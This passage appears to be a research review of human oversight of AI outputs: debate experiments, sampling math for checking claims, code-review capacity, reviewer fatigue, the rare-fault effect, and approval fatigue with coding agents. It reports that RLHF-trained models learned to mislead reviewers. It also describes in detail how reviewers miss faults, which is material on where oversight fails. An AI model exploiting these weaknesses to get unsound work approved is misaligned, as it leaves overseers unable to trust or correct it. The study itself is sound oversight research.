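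The longer version of the paper, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues' *Confirmation bias* (2025), describes another ten people who researched the same questions without seeing GPT-4's answers. They also averaged 73%, but their scores ranged from 50% to 90%, and the best two beat all 106 participants in the main experiment. Their standard deviation was 12 percentage points, compared with 4 to 6 in the main groups. This is weak evidence, because the group was small and not randomly assigned, but it is what one would expect if most people defer once they see the model's answer, since everyone who always defers gets the same score. Testing reviewers with the model's answer in view may therefore hide large differences in what they could find out for themselves.

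Recchia and colleagues tested two simple kinds of help on two-option questions, and they say their findings reveal little about how promising scalable oversight is in general. They expect that confirmation bias could be weaker with better methods, or with expert reviewers who find the answers easier to evaluate.

### Showing reviewers both sides

One way to counter confirmation bias is to present the case against an answer along with the case for it. In AI debate, two models argue for opposing answers and a person decides between them. Its proponents hope that lies are harder to defend than to refute.

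Before their main experiment, Recchia and colleagues tried a one-round version. They gave 192 people four questions each, three of which GPT-3.5 had answered correctly and one incorrectly, and let them chat with the model. Half the participants first read an argument for each option. They scored 73%, compared with 69% for the other half and 75% for the model alone. On the questions the model got wrong, those who read the arguments were more accurate than those who didn't, although the team had not planned this comparison.

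Across both groups, people correctly answered 72 of the 192 questions that the model had got wrong (38%), fewer than the half expected from random guessing. In 20 of the 72 cases, the model had switched to the right answer during the conversation. In 40, participants had caught the model contradicting itself, worked out the answer by probing it in different ways, or both. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions would probably fail against a model that deceives competently or holds consistent but mistaken beliefs.

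Results for debate were more encouraging in a newer, larger study, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), which ran five experiments with 507 non-experts. Participants chose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar scientific or technical development, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, with three turns of up to 100 words for each. Accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. Among people who heard from a single AI adviser, which argued for the false statement half the time, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

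People in the debate group started below 50% partly because the researchers had made sure that about half of participants held a false belief about the topic. Their final score was still not far above chance. Combining several people's judgments in a vote weighted by confidence did better, with accuracy rising from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate with each other brought no improvement.

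Confidence was also more informative here than in Recchia and colleagues' main experiment. After a debate, 61.3% of all judgments were right, compared with 74.0% of those made with a confidence of at least 75 out of 100. A pipeline could keep the confident judgments and send the rest to someone else, but about one in four of those it kept would still be wrong.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that earlier experiments also found people more accurate with a debate than with a single adviser that argues for the wrong answer half the time. But that adviser is an easy baseline to beat, because a person who always agrees with it scores only 50%. Recchia and colleagues use the term open consultancy for an arrangement in which the adviser is a model that gives its own best answer. A person who always agrees with that model scores as well as the model does. When they published,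 they knew of no test with human reviewers in which any oversight method had beaten open consultancy with a frontier model as the adviser.

Carro and colleagues' results suggest that non-experts would find it difficult to check expert-level work on their questions, even with help. Five models weaker than the debater answered about 85% to 93% of the questions correctly before seeing any debate. Copying any of those models' answers would have been far more accurate than relying on the people who read the debates. This comparison is a little unfair to debate, which is meant to protect people when a model does not answer honestly. But if the model is honest, replacing its answers with these reviewers' verdicts would reduce accuracy.

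The methods also remain largely experimental. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a frontier AI lab using scalable oversight protocols in production.

### Splitting a large judgment into small ones

Another form of help breaks a task into decisions that a non-expert can make. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (Zhou, Xi and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to software specifications, before the model writes any code. When a person asks for a recipe-sharing website, for example, the system divides the project into small parts and asks the person to choose between options or rank them for each one. The person can reply that they don't care or don't know. Their answers shape the later questions, and at the end the system writes a requirements document. The score is the share of requirements on a hidden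 list that the document satisfies.

| Model | Coding tool, no questions | Ordinary conversation | Small decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.481 | 0.503 | 0.670 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.597 | 0.565 | 0.618 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.464 | 0.359 | 0.554 |

Zhou and colleagues highlight a 54% improvement, which is Gemini's gain over ordinary conversation. But ordinary conversation with Gemini produced a worse document than a coding tool that asked no questions. Letting the tool write the document alone is the equivalent of deference here, and the gains over that baseline are 39% for GPT-5, 19% for Gemini and 4% for Claude.

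In these comparisons, one language model played the users and another scored the documents. The test with a real user involved one hired non-expert and ten cases. Scores rose as the person answered more questions.

Writing a specification also differs from review because people know best what they want from a website, and the model has to learn it from them. Someone who can choose between two ways of signing in may still be unable to tell whether the finished code handles passwords safely.

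Splitting up a task helps reviewers only if the parts are easier to judge than the whole. According to *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), current methods rely on one person being able to judge each part clearly and correctly. The paper gives a counterexample from AI safety research, in which someone might have to decide how much an experiment on one model reveals about whether another model is scheming. Experts can disagree about that, and a mistake there could invalidate the whole assessment.

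### Comparing assisted reviewers with simple deference

These experiments show why a pipeline should not score assisted reviewers by accuracy alone. Suppose a model gets 75 answers out of 100 right. One reviewer approves everything and is right 75% of the time. Another rejects 15 of the 25 wrong answers, along with 15 of the 75 right ones, and is also right 75% of the time. But 25% of the answers the first reviewer approves are wrong, compared with 14% for the second. Scoring the wrong answers separately shows the difference, because the first reviewer catches none of them and the second catches 60%.

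To be more accurate than simple deference, a reviewer has to correct more answers than they spoil. With p again for the share of faulty answers, D for the detection rate and F for the false-alarm rate, this means

$$pD > (1-p)F.$$

When a quarter of a model's answers are wrong, people checking them will be more accurate than the model only if they reject wrong answers at more than three times the rate they reject right ones. The people who chatted with GPT-3.5 rejected 38% of the wrong answers and about 18% of the right ones, a ratio of roughly two, so they were less accurate than the model.

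The better the model, the harder this condition is to meet. If only 5% of answers are wrong, the detection rate has to be more than 19 times the false-alarm rate. A reviewer who catches 90% of faults and rejects 10% of sound answers would be right 90% of the time, while approving everything would be right 95% of the time. It would be a mistake to conclude that this reviewer is useless. If a miss does c times as much harm as a false alarm, review is worthwhile, leaving aside its cost, when

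$$c\,pD > (1-p)F,$$

which holds for this reviewer once a miss is a little more than twice as harmful as a false alarm. Where one missed fault could injure a patient or expose a database, that is a low bar. The comparison with deference should therefore use the harm from each kind of error, and not just count them.

Measuring a reviewer's detection rate precisely requires showing them many wrong answers. Each participant in Recchia and colleagues' main experiment saw only twelve. If someone caught 40% of them, the standard error would be about 14 percentage points. With a model that is right 95% of the time, 48 ordinary questions would include only two or three errors.

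A correct rejection may also be lucky, especially when there are only two possible verdicts. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *FindTheFlaws*, argue that researchers should check whether a reviewer has found the actual error. They provide faulty solutions in medicine, mathematics, science, coding and Lojban, with expert notes on where the reasoning goes wrong. Lucky rejections do occur, at least among AI raters. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), reviewers examined correct rejections by a weak pairing of Qwen models and classed 30% to 75% of them, depending on the format, as lucky, because the models had not done the work that would justify them. Asking human reviewers to name the fault would expose their lucky rejections too, but each rejection would take a little more time.

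A reviewer can carry out a sound check badly. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* allows for this by basing its guarantees on how often the check passes a false claim and how often the person performs it incorrectly. If neither rate exceeds 10%, a false claim survives one round of checking at most 20% of the time and three independent rounds less than 1% of the time. The rounds are not independent if the reviewer misunderstands the subject in the same way each time. The guarantees also require figures for both rates in each application, so somebody has to measure the reviewers first.

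## How review time and output length limit what gets checked

A reviewer who knows the subject can still run out of time. When an output is long, reviewers either check part of it and judge the whole, or go through all of it quickly. How much they miss depends on the length of the output, the number of faults in it and how well they spot faults in the time they have.

### Checking some of the claims

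Suppose an output makes N factual claims, of which k are false. A reviewer picks b claims at random and checks them perfectly. There are C(N, b) ways to pick b claims out of N, and C(N−k, b) of them avoid every false claim, so the chance of finding at least one false claim is

$$1 - \frac{\binom{N-k}{b}}{\binom{N}{b}}.$$

If an output contains two false claims and a reviewer checks five claims at random, the chance of finding at least one false claim is about 45% for an output of 20 claims and about 10% for an output of 100, although the reviewer does the same amount of work in both cases.

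Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *More Claims, Less Evidence*, work out how far to trust an output that has passed such a check. With p again for the share of faulty outputs, let q be the chance that a faulty output passes, which is the fraction in the formula above. Sound outputs always pass if the checks are perfect, so the share of passing outputs that are sound is

$$\frac{1-p}{(1-p) + p\,q}.$$

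The table shows what five checks achieve when half of all outputs contain two false claims and the other half contain none.

| Claims per output | Faulty outputs that pass | All outputs that pass | Passing outputs that are sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 22% | 61% | 82% |
| 20 | 55% | 78% | 64% |
| 40 | 76% | 88% | 57% |
| 80 | 88% | 94% | 53% |

When an output contains 80 claims, passing review barely raises the chance that it is sound above the 50% it had before review. At that length, the approval rate has also risen from 61% to 94%, which the people running a pipeline could easily take as a sign of better work.

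If accepting a faulty output does four times as much harm as accepting a sound one does good, approval makes sense only when at least 80% of the outputs that pass review are sound. Five checks are enough to reach that level for an output of 10 claims, but not for one of 20. Bańka and Chudziak calculate that an output of 80 claims needs 40 checks. A 90% target requires 7 checks for 10 claims and 53 for 80. If the number of false claims stays the same, the number of checks needed grows roughly in proportion to the output's length.

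The problem is much milder when the number of errors grows with the length of the output. If a fifth of the claims in every faulty output are false, about 76% of the 80-claim outputs that pass five checks are still sound. The hardest outputs to check this way are long and almost entirely correct, and a better model will presumably write more of those. One remedy is to ask the model for shorter outputs.

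Bańka and Chudziak also ran simulations on claims from two fact-checking datasets, and the results closely matched the formula. They were almost certain to match, because a program chose the claims at random and the datasets' labels took the place of the reviewer. The simulations therefore confirm the arithmetic but don't test how people check claims.

### When the checks themselves can fail

Bańka and Chudziak leave imperfect checks to future work, but the formula is easy to extend if the reviewer's mistakes are independent of each other. Let D be the chance that the reviewer recognizes a false claim when checking it, and P(j) the chance that the sample contains exactly j false claims. A faulty output then passes with probability

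$$q = \sum_{j} P(j)\,(1-D)^{j}.$$

For the output with 20 claims, two of them false, a random sample of five contains neither false claim 55% of the time, one of them 39% of the time and both 5% of the time. With D at 60%, the output passes with probability 0.55 + 0.39 × 0.4 + 0.05 × 0.16, or about 72%. The reviewer therefore has a 28% chance of catching at least one false claim, compared with 45% if D were 100%.

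Extra checks only partly compensate for a reviewer missing false claims. For an output of 80 claims, meeting the 80% target now takes 67 checks instead of 40. The 90% target cannot be met, because even a reviewer who checks every claim will miss both false ones 16% of the time, so at most 86% of passing outputs will be sound.

False alarms also add up as the reviewer checks more claims. If the reviewer wrongly objects to 5% of true claims, and one objection is enough to reject the output, then the reviewer will reject a completely sound output 23% of the time when checking five claims and 64% of the time when checking twenty.

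A reviewer with half an hour therefore has to choose between a few careful checks and many quick ones. Suppose the reviewer has a 90% chance of recognizing a false claim in six minutes and a 50% chance in two. For the output with 20 claims, five careful checks catch a fault 41% of the time and fifteen quick ones 61% of the time, though the quick checks also create more chances for false alarms. If the chance in two minutes were only 20%, the quick checks would catch a fault just 28% of the time, and careful checks would be better. The right choice depends on how fast a particular reviewer's detection rate falls as time gets shorter, which the people running a pipeline can learn only by measuring it.

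### When there are more outputs than hours

The same squeeze affects whole pipelines. Gan (2026), in *Execution and Evaluation*, a paper on AI and the labour market, gives a formula for the share of the work that people and machines together can check:

$$\phi = \min\left\{1,\; m + (1-m)\,\frac{V}{\kappa G}\right\}.$$

G is the number of outputs that need a verdict, and κ is the amount of human checking each one takes, so κG is the total human load. V is the available human capacity, in the same units. The symbol m is the share of checking that machines can do at any volume, for example by running automatic tests. The "min" caps the result at 100%.

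Suppose 100 outputs arrive each week, each takes half an hour of a person's time, and reviewers have 25 hours between them. The human load is 50 hours, so reviewers can cover half of it. If machines handle 20% of the checking, the checked share is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. Doubling either the number of outputs or the time each one takes would lower the share to 0.4, because the human load is the product of the two.

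Gan notes that the formula leaves out how reviewers spread their attention and how many of the unchecked outputs are faulty. The formula also treats κ as fixed, although a reviewer under pressure can halve it by reading less carefully. In the example, spending 15 minutes on each output would nominally raise the checked share to 100%. If a proper check catches 90% of faults, properly checking 60% of the work catches 54% of them. Rushing through all the outputs is better only if it catches more than 54%.

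Something like this may be happening in peer review. Gan finds that each paper submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, has continued to receive about four reviews since 2021 despite the surge in submissions. But reviews have become shorter since 2022, and reviewers report less confidence in them. A reviewer can read a paper carefully and still write a short review, so this is only weak evidence that reviewers are checking papers less thoroughly.

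### What people look at in a long agent run

The formulas above assume that reviewers choose claims at random, but people reviewing an AI agent's work seem to choose the easiest parts to check. In the last experiment of the agent studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, nine of the twelve participants described checking things like arithmetic, where the right answer is clear, and participants often missed errors elsewhere. Extra checks don't help if the reviewer never samples the part of the output that contains the error.

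The agent, Magentic-UI, browses the web and records its steps, with screenshots, in a trace. In the first study, twelve employees of a large technology company used it for tasks such as calculating how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the twelve completed attempts at that task ended in a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent could not find the price for a child and estimated it, and only three participants noticed.

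A second study compared three ways to summarize a trace. Participants recognized 39% of wrong answers as wrong when shown a flowchart of the agent's steps. They recognized 65% when shown a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, but spent about two minutes longer on each. The tasks differed between displays, so the comparison is rough.

The team then built a new display around requirements and assumptions, with links to the relevant steps, and compared it with the original in a test with twelve new people. Each person used each display to judge four outputs, two right and two wrong, with about five minutes per output.

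| | Original display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Average time | 233 s | 221 s |
| Average time when catching a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s |
| Average confidence, from 1 to 7 | 4.2 | 4.6 |
| Confidence when approving a right answer | 5.0 | 4.7 |
| Confidence when approving a wrong answer | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The new display added two correct verdicts out of 48. The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display. The two extra correct verdicts came from right answers that participants had rejected with the original display.

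The new display may even have removed a useful warning. With the original display, participants were less sure of the wrong answers they approved than of the right ones, and a pipeline could have used that difference to choose which approvals to recheck. With the new display, the difference disappeared. Participants missed only eleven errors with each display, and the 95% confidence intervals are wide. Only the last difference in the table has an interval that excludes zero, and it barely does, so the gain in speed is uncertain too.

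Participants could use the web freely, and many redid the task themselves. Several said they wouldn't put in that much effort in everyday life, so the detection rate in ordinary use is probably lower than 13 in 24. The trace also doesn't show some faults, because they involve information the agent never looked at. One participant said, "I can only check like certain facts if they're right or wrong".

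Reviewers can seem to cope well with much longer outputs if most of the work is bad. In *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), people judged AI agents' attempts at freelance projects that had taken professionals 28.9 hours on average. The judges had a fixed time for each project and compared the attempt with the professional's own work. They agreed with each other more than 94% of the time. However, the best agent at the time completed only 2.5% of the projects acceptably, and two judges who each approved 2.5% of projects at random would agree 95% of the time. When nearly every attempt has a major flaw, a quick look is enough to reject it. Current agents are much better, so the same amount of time may be far less adequate for judging their work.

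### Training on the verdicts of limited reviewers

Training on reviewers' verdicts penalizes only the faults they notice, so it can lower the detection rate even if the reviewers don't change. Suppose reviewers can spot the fault in 60 of 100 faulty outputs in the time they have. If training eliminates 50 of those 60 and none of the other 40, then 50 faulty outputs remain and reviewers can spot the fault in 10 of them. The model has improved, but reviewers still miss 40 faulty outputs, and the detection rate has fallen from 60% to 20%.

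Worse, training can also make the same mistakes harder to see. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, found this in two models with about 7 billion parameters, small by current standards. They trained the models on stand-ins for human approval and had people judge outputs from before and after training, without telling them which was which. Reviewers had three minutes to judge an answer about a long text, with the text in front of them, and ten minutes to judge a program, which they could run and test. The table shows the share of wrong outputs that reviewers approved.

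| What the model was rewarded for | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that people judging similar answers would accept | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Answers that users of a public chatbot site would prefer | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs that pass two very simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models barely became more accurate, but their wrong outputs became more convincing. Wen and colleagues counted misses only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it failed does not explain the increase in misses.

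The reviewers also put no less effort into checking the trained model's work. They used the full three minutes on answers from both versions, and for programs they spent slightly longer on the trained model's work and wrote slightly more tests for it. Still, 71% to 90% of them, depending on the setting, made more mistakes when judging the trained model than when judging the original. When the team rewarded a model for being correct, it became more accurate, and its wrong outputs misled people far less often. The training method was otherwise the same, which suggests that the flawed reward was the cause.

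The experiment provides weaker evidence about time. The people whose judgments shaped the first reward had no time limit, so haste cannot explain its flaws. The reward for programs does reflect the shortcuts reviewers take when they have little time. In a pilot study, reviewers wrote an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program, so Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests. This reward's correlation with a reviewer's verdict was 0.59, close to the 0.63 correlation between two reviewers' verdicts. The team did not vary the time limits, so we can't tell how much of the drop in error detection longer reviews would have reversed.

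In the first setting, the detection rate fell from 59% to 35% with the same pool of reviewers and the same three minutes of review time. Anyone who assigned work after the training using detection rates measured before it would have badly overestimated these reviewers.

### Whether review is the bottleneck in software firms

The effect of growing output on review can be studied in software firms because their tools record every change and every review. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) uses such records from 718 firms to compare those that adopted AI coding agents with those that adopted them later or not at all. In the August version, agents increased the lines of code written by 30% and the number of pull requests, which are changes submitted for review, by 23%. The number of finished tasks did not rise significantly, and the estimates rule out an increase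 of more than 12%. Reviews took longer and involved more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision.

Woodruff's (2026) blog post *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* summarizes a November revision of the paper with newer data from 655 firms. Pull requests are up 35.7% and finished tasks are up 13.7%, though the increase in finished tasks is of borderline significance. Changes take 56.1% longer to get approved after submission. Firms have moved people from writing code to reviewing it, and review labour has grown by 43.4%. This is slightly more than the growth in pull requests, so volume alone probably doesn't explain the delays. Each change also seems to need more work, with 38.6% more comments. Both G and κ in the capacity formula have gone up.

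The number of bug reports per developer did not change significantly, which Woodruff takes as a sign that reviewers are catching the extra faults. This is plausible, but people only report bugs they notice. Woodruff also points out that the data do not record serious failures such as outages.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm whose chief technology officer wanted to double the number of completed pull requests per engineer. The firm met that target in ten months. Each reviewer handled about twice as many pull requests, automated review soon covered more of them than people did, and the remaining human reviews were increasingly approvals without any comment. The rates at which developers later reversed or repaired changes stayed flat. A firm like this may never see a long review queue, because reviewers can keep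 pace by checking less.

Awan (2026), in *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?*, found that reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive in 103 software projects after agents arrived. Reviews changed in the same way in projects without agents, so the cause is more likely a wider change in how people develop software than the agents themselves.

There is also less evidence that review is the main bottleneck than that it is a bottleneck at all. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (2026), which covers more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub, estimates that AI tools increased saved code changes by 180% but software releases by only 30%. It attributes the gap to human bottlenecks in general, which could include deciding what to build as well as reviewing code. Kerner (2026), in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, describes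 a survey, sponsored by a seller of AI code review, in which 45% of 377 engineers and managers called review capacity the biggest bottleneck in delivering software.

The most direct test would be to speed up review alone and see whether firms finish more software. Chen and Stratton have only simulated this. According to Woodruff, their model predicts that output will grow by 57.8% by 2031 if review continues at its current pace, and by 341.4% if it speeds up as much as coding does. Forecasts that far ahead depend heavily on the model's assumptions, but the gap between these two gives firms a strong motive to speed up review, whether or not it stays as thorough.

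Hiring more reviewers may not help much in the short run. In the November data, reviewers who already knew the code did 82.8% of the reviews, and new reviewers would need time to learn it.

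## How workload and repetition reduce attention

A reviewer who catches 90% of faults in a test on Monday morning may catch far fewer on Thursday afternoon, even with the same knowledge and the same time per output. Four effects can cause such a drop. Fatigue builds up within a session as the reviewer makes judgment after judgment. Habituation develops over weeks, as a reviewer who keeps seeing sound work from the same source starts to look less closely. The rare-fault effect, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect, is the tendency to miss faults because they seldom occur. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer and overlook evidence against it.

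These effects often occur together, but a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

| Effect | What brings it on | Would a night's rest help? |
|---|---|---|
| Fatigue | Many checks in one session | Yes |
| Habituation | Weeks of mostly sound outputs | Probably not much |
| Rare-fault effect | A low share of faulty outputs | No |
| Automation bias | Seeing a machine's answer | No |

Skills that fade over months for lack of practice are a separate problem.

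### Faults that seldom appear

Psychologists study the rare-fault effect by having people search many pictures for a target and varying how often it appears. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, who pioneered these experiments, found that people miss far more targets when targets are rare. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, report that making targets rare can by itself raise the miss rate from 10% to 30% or 40%. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* lists airport screeners and drivers among those affected and describes the effect as stubborn.

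In *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe slipped 100 mammograms, 50 with cancer and 50 without, into the daily work of 14 radiologists over nine months. This raised the share of scans with cancer only from about 0.3% to about 1%, and none of the radiologists reported recognizing a planted case. Nine months later, six of them read all 100 scans in a single session. The radiologists had missed 30% of the cancers in their daily work, but the six missed only 12% of the same cancers in the session, where half the scans had cancer. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that had gone unnoticed in daily work.

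The radiologists knew that the later session was an experiment, so the two settings differed in more than the number of cancers. Evans and colleagues explain that a cleaner comparison is impossible because radiologists would notice at once if half their patients had cancer, and no laboratory could ask them to read the thousands of healthy scans needed to make cancer rare.

False alarms were less common in the clinic too (20% against 27%, although this difference could be due to chance). Fewer detections and fewer false alarms together suggest that people demand more evidence before they report a rare target. Caruso and colleagues found the same pattern when they combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's criterion moved towards "nothing there" by 1.8 standard deviations on average, while their sensitivity hardly changed. Professionals showed no sign of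 being less susceptible than novices. The true shift is probably smaller, because smaller studies reported larger shifts, which often means that weak results went unpublished.

The shift was also larger when people learned after each verdict whether it was right. If faults are rare, they mostly learn that approving was correct. Without feedback, people in some classification tasks have even shifted the other way and started counting borderline cases as targets. Many reviewers of AI outputs seldom find out whether they were right, so laboratory results may overstate the effect for them.

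Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people search for targets that appeared 10% or 50% of the time, and attributed most misses of the rarer targets to wandering attention. Other misses are slips, which an undo button would help with. People answer too quickly, realize that the target was there, and fix the mistake if they can change their last response.

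### Why a more accurate model's errors are harder to catch

As a model improves, its faults become rarer, and reviewers may therefore catch a smaller share of them. This can happen even to a reviewer who never gets tired or bored. Suppose a reviewer has a constant d′ of 2 and sets the threshold for rejection to maximize the number of correct verdicts. The signal detection model described earlier then gives these results.

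| Outputs that are faulty | Faulty outputs rejected | Sound outputs rejected | Approved outputs that are faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 84% | 16% | 16% |
| 10% | 46% | 1.8% | 5.8% |
| 1% | 10% | 0.05% | 0.9% |

When only 1% of outputs are faulty, most of those that look suspicious are sound, so a reviewer maximizes accuracy by rejecting very few. Approval then provides almost no assurance, since it lowers the chance of a fault only from 1% to 0.9%. Real reviewers reject more than this. The radiologists rejected a fifth of the healthy scans in ordinary work, presumably because they considered a missed cancer much worse than an unnecessary follow-up. But scoring a pipeline's reviewers on accuracy alone encourages them to approve nearly everything.

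Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon argue that it costs more to keep people vigilant as AI becomes more reliable (described in Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*). *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) proves more generally that if pay depends only on the accuracy of the final output, the cost of sustaining any effort at all grows without limit as the model's error rate approaches zero.

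A simple example shows why. Suppose a proper check costs the reviewer $2 worth of effort and catches 80% of faults, and the employer pays a bonus for each output that turns out to be correct. If a share p of the outputs is faulty, checking raises the reviewer's chance of the bonus by 0.8p. Checking is worth the effort only if the bonus is at least

$$\frac{2}{0.8\,p}.$$

The reviewer earns more per hour of effort by approving everything unread if the bonus is below $25 when 10% of outputs are faulty, $250 when 1% are, or $2,500 when 0.1% are.

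Reviewers can miss fewer faults in total with a better model, even if they catch a smaller share of them. Using the radiologists' figures for illustration, suppose reviewers catch 88% of faults when 10% of outputs are faulty and 70% when 1% are. Out of 1,000 outputs, they miss 12 faults with the weaker model and three with the better one. However, people may give the better model more work. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, points out that the number of undetected errors is the product of the volume, the error rate and the miss rate. In this example, giving the better model four times as much work would bring missed faults back to 12.

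### Accepting a machine's answer

Automation bias occurs even when the machine is unreliable. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions on which an AI model had low confidence, the ones most worth sending to a person. The model answered 76 of them incorrectly, and people who saw its outputs adopted its wrong answers more than half the time. One form of AI help raised their accuracy well above the unassisted level on the questions the model got right, but made no meaningful difference on those it got wrong.

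The bias can also change what people look at. *Does using artificial intelligence assistance accelerate skill decay and hinder skill development* cites evidence that people with automated help cross-check information less often. This differs from setting a stricter threshold for calling something an error, because a reviewer who never opens the source document has no sense that something is wrong to weigh against that threshold.

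People may also fail to notice when a machine gets worse. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, 48 participants made diagnoses with an AI system whose reliability declined during the experiment. Only six (12.5%) reported afterwards that they had noticed, and 18 (37.5%) did so when asked directly about changes in the system. Their average trust rating fell from 3.40 to 3.03, so some may have sensed a problem they couldn't name. The half who made their own diagnosis before seeing the system's became less confident in their judgments, even though these got no worse. Some may have blamed themselves when they disagreed with the failing system.

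### Rising approval in code review

Habituation takes longer to study, but code-hosting sites keep the records researchers need. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) used GitHub reviews from 2025, when AI agents such as Copilot and Devin were submitting changes to public projects. They selected the 400 people who had reviewed at least ten of these changes, which gave them 11,429 reviews over about seven months. They sorted the reviews into ten groups (deciles) by how much experience the reviewer had with agents' work at the time.

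| | First decile | Last decile |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews that approved the change | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Reviews that requested changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on the code per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words of comment per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

Approval rose by 14.5 percentage points, and comments per review fell by 22%. When Yu and colleagues compared the earlier and later halves of each person's reviews, approval rose by less, from 30.1% to 36.8%. This smaller increase is the safer estimate, because frequent reviewers may account for more of the last decile than of the first. Of the reviewers, 52% became more approving and 28% became less so.

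Yu and colleagues think habituation explains this best, but another possible explanation is that the code improved. The agents received updates during 2025, and a perfectly attentive reviewer would approve more of a better agent's work. The researchers had no measure of code quality over time and acknowledge that they cannot rule this out.

Their strongest argument is that reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most, whereas someone who had simply come to trust the agents would approve more changes but inspect them just as closely. However, the number of comments is only a rough guide to how closely reviewers looked, because better code gives even a careful reviewer less to write about.

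The comparison with human programmers has the same weakness. In the same projects, the approval rate for changes written by people fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, while the rate for agents' changes rose from 30.7% in January to 41.7% in July. Reviewers are therefore unlikely to have become more lenient about everything, but the rates would also have diverged this way if the agents had improved and the people had not. The typical change stayed the same size, but this doesn't rule out that improvement, because a better change need not be shorter.

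Yu and colleagues also found that approval depended more on how many agent changes a person had reviewed than on the date. This counts against the rival explanation that updates improved the agents' code, since an update reaches everyone at the same time. However, reviewers gain experience as the months pass, so experience and date are hard to separate. Reviewers who also assign work to agents may have learned which tasks suit the agents, in which case experience itself would lead to better code.

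The median time from a change's submission to its review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, but most of that could be time in a queue. To decide between the explanations, researchers would need to follow approved changes and count the bugs, or plant known faults both early and late in each reviewer's experience.

### Longer runs of the same label

Labelling projects can record the exact time of every decision, which gives another way to look for failing attention. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) had three students who were native Setswana speakers label 3,565 Setswana tweets as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or indeterminate. After a short training round, the students worked through seven batches. Their agreement, measured by a version of kappa, fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the last.

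The students increasingly gave the same label several times in a row. The average run lengthened from about 1.4 or 1.5 labels in training to between 1.7 and 1.9 in the last two batches. The increase was clearest for two students, who also produced more runs of five or more identical labels from the fifth batch on. Abdulmumin and colleagues interpret this as labelling on autopilot.

Long runs of the same label are a reason to recheck someone's work, but they don't prove that it is careless. If tweets came in random order with the finished dataset's mix of labels, correct labelling would produce an average run of about 1.6 tweets. A batch with a larger share of neutral tweets would produce longer runs even if the labeller stayed attentive.

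Speed was an even poorer warning sign. The typical time spent on each tweet fell from about 20 seconds to under nine, but the largest drop came between the first two batches, when agreement was stable. Agreement fell most sharply between the fourth and fifth batches, after the students had stopped getting faster. Flagging only unusually quick reviewers would not have revealed the decline.

The best predictor of agreement was the time between the three students' labels for a tweet. Agreement was 0.98 when all three labelled it within a minute of each other and 0.65 when the first and last labels were more than a day apart. The gaps grew during the project, averaging over 20 days in the last batch. Abdulmumin and colleagues note that the later batches coincided with tests and coursework deadlines.

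The three annotators labeled the same tweet within a minute of each other 901 times, so they may well have been working side by side. They were supposed to work independently. If they sometimes discussed a tweet, the early agreement was too high, and part of the decline was not caused by reduced attention. With only three annotators, it is impossible to tell how much.

### Approvals in a deployed coding agent

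Users of coding agents may review dozens of proposed actions in a day. Claude Code traditionally asked for permission before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests, and attributes inattentive clicking to "approval fatigue". By August, the share was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). However, users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, perhaps because they find a plan easier to judge than a command or have stronger opinions about it.

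Careful users can still have a high approval rate. If one command in a thousand is dangerous, a perfect reviewer will approve 99.9% of them. To test whether people notice dangerous commands, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced the text of one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did not run anything dangerous. Only 143 testers (13.6%) caught it. The detection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

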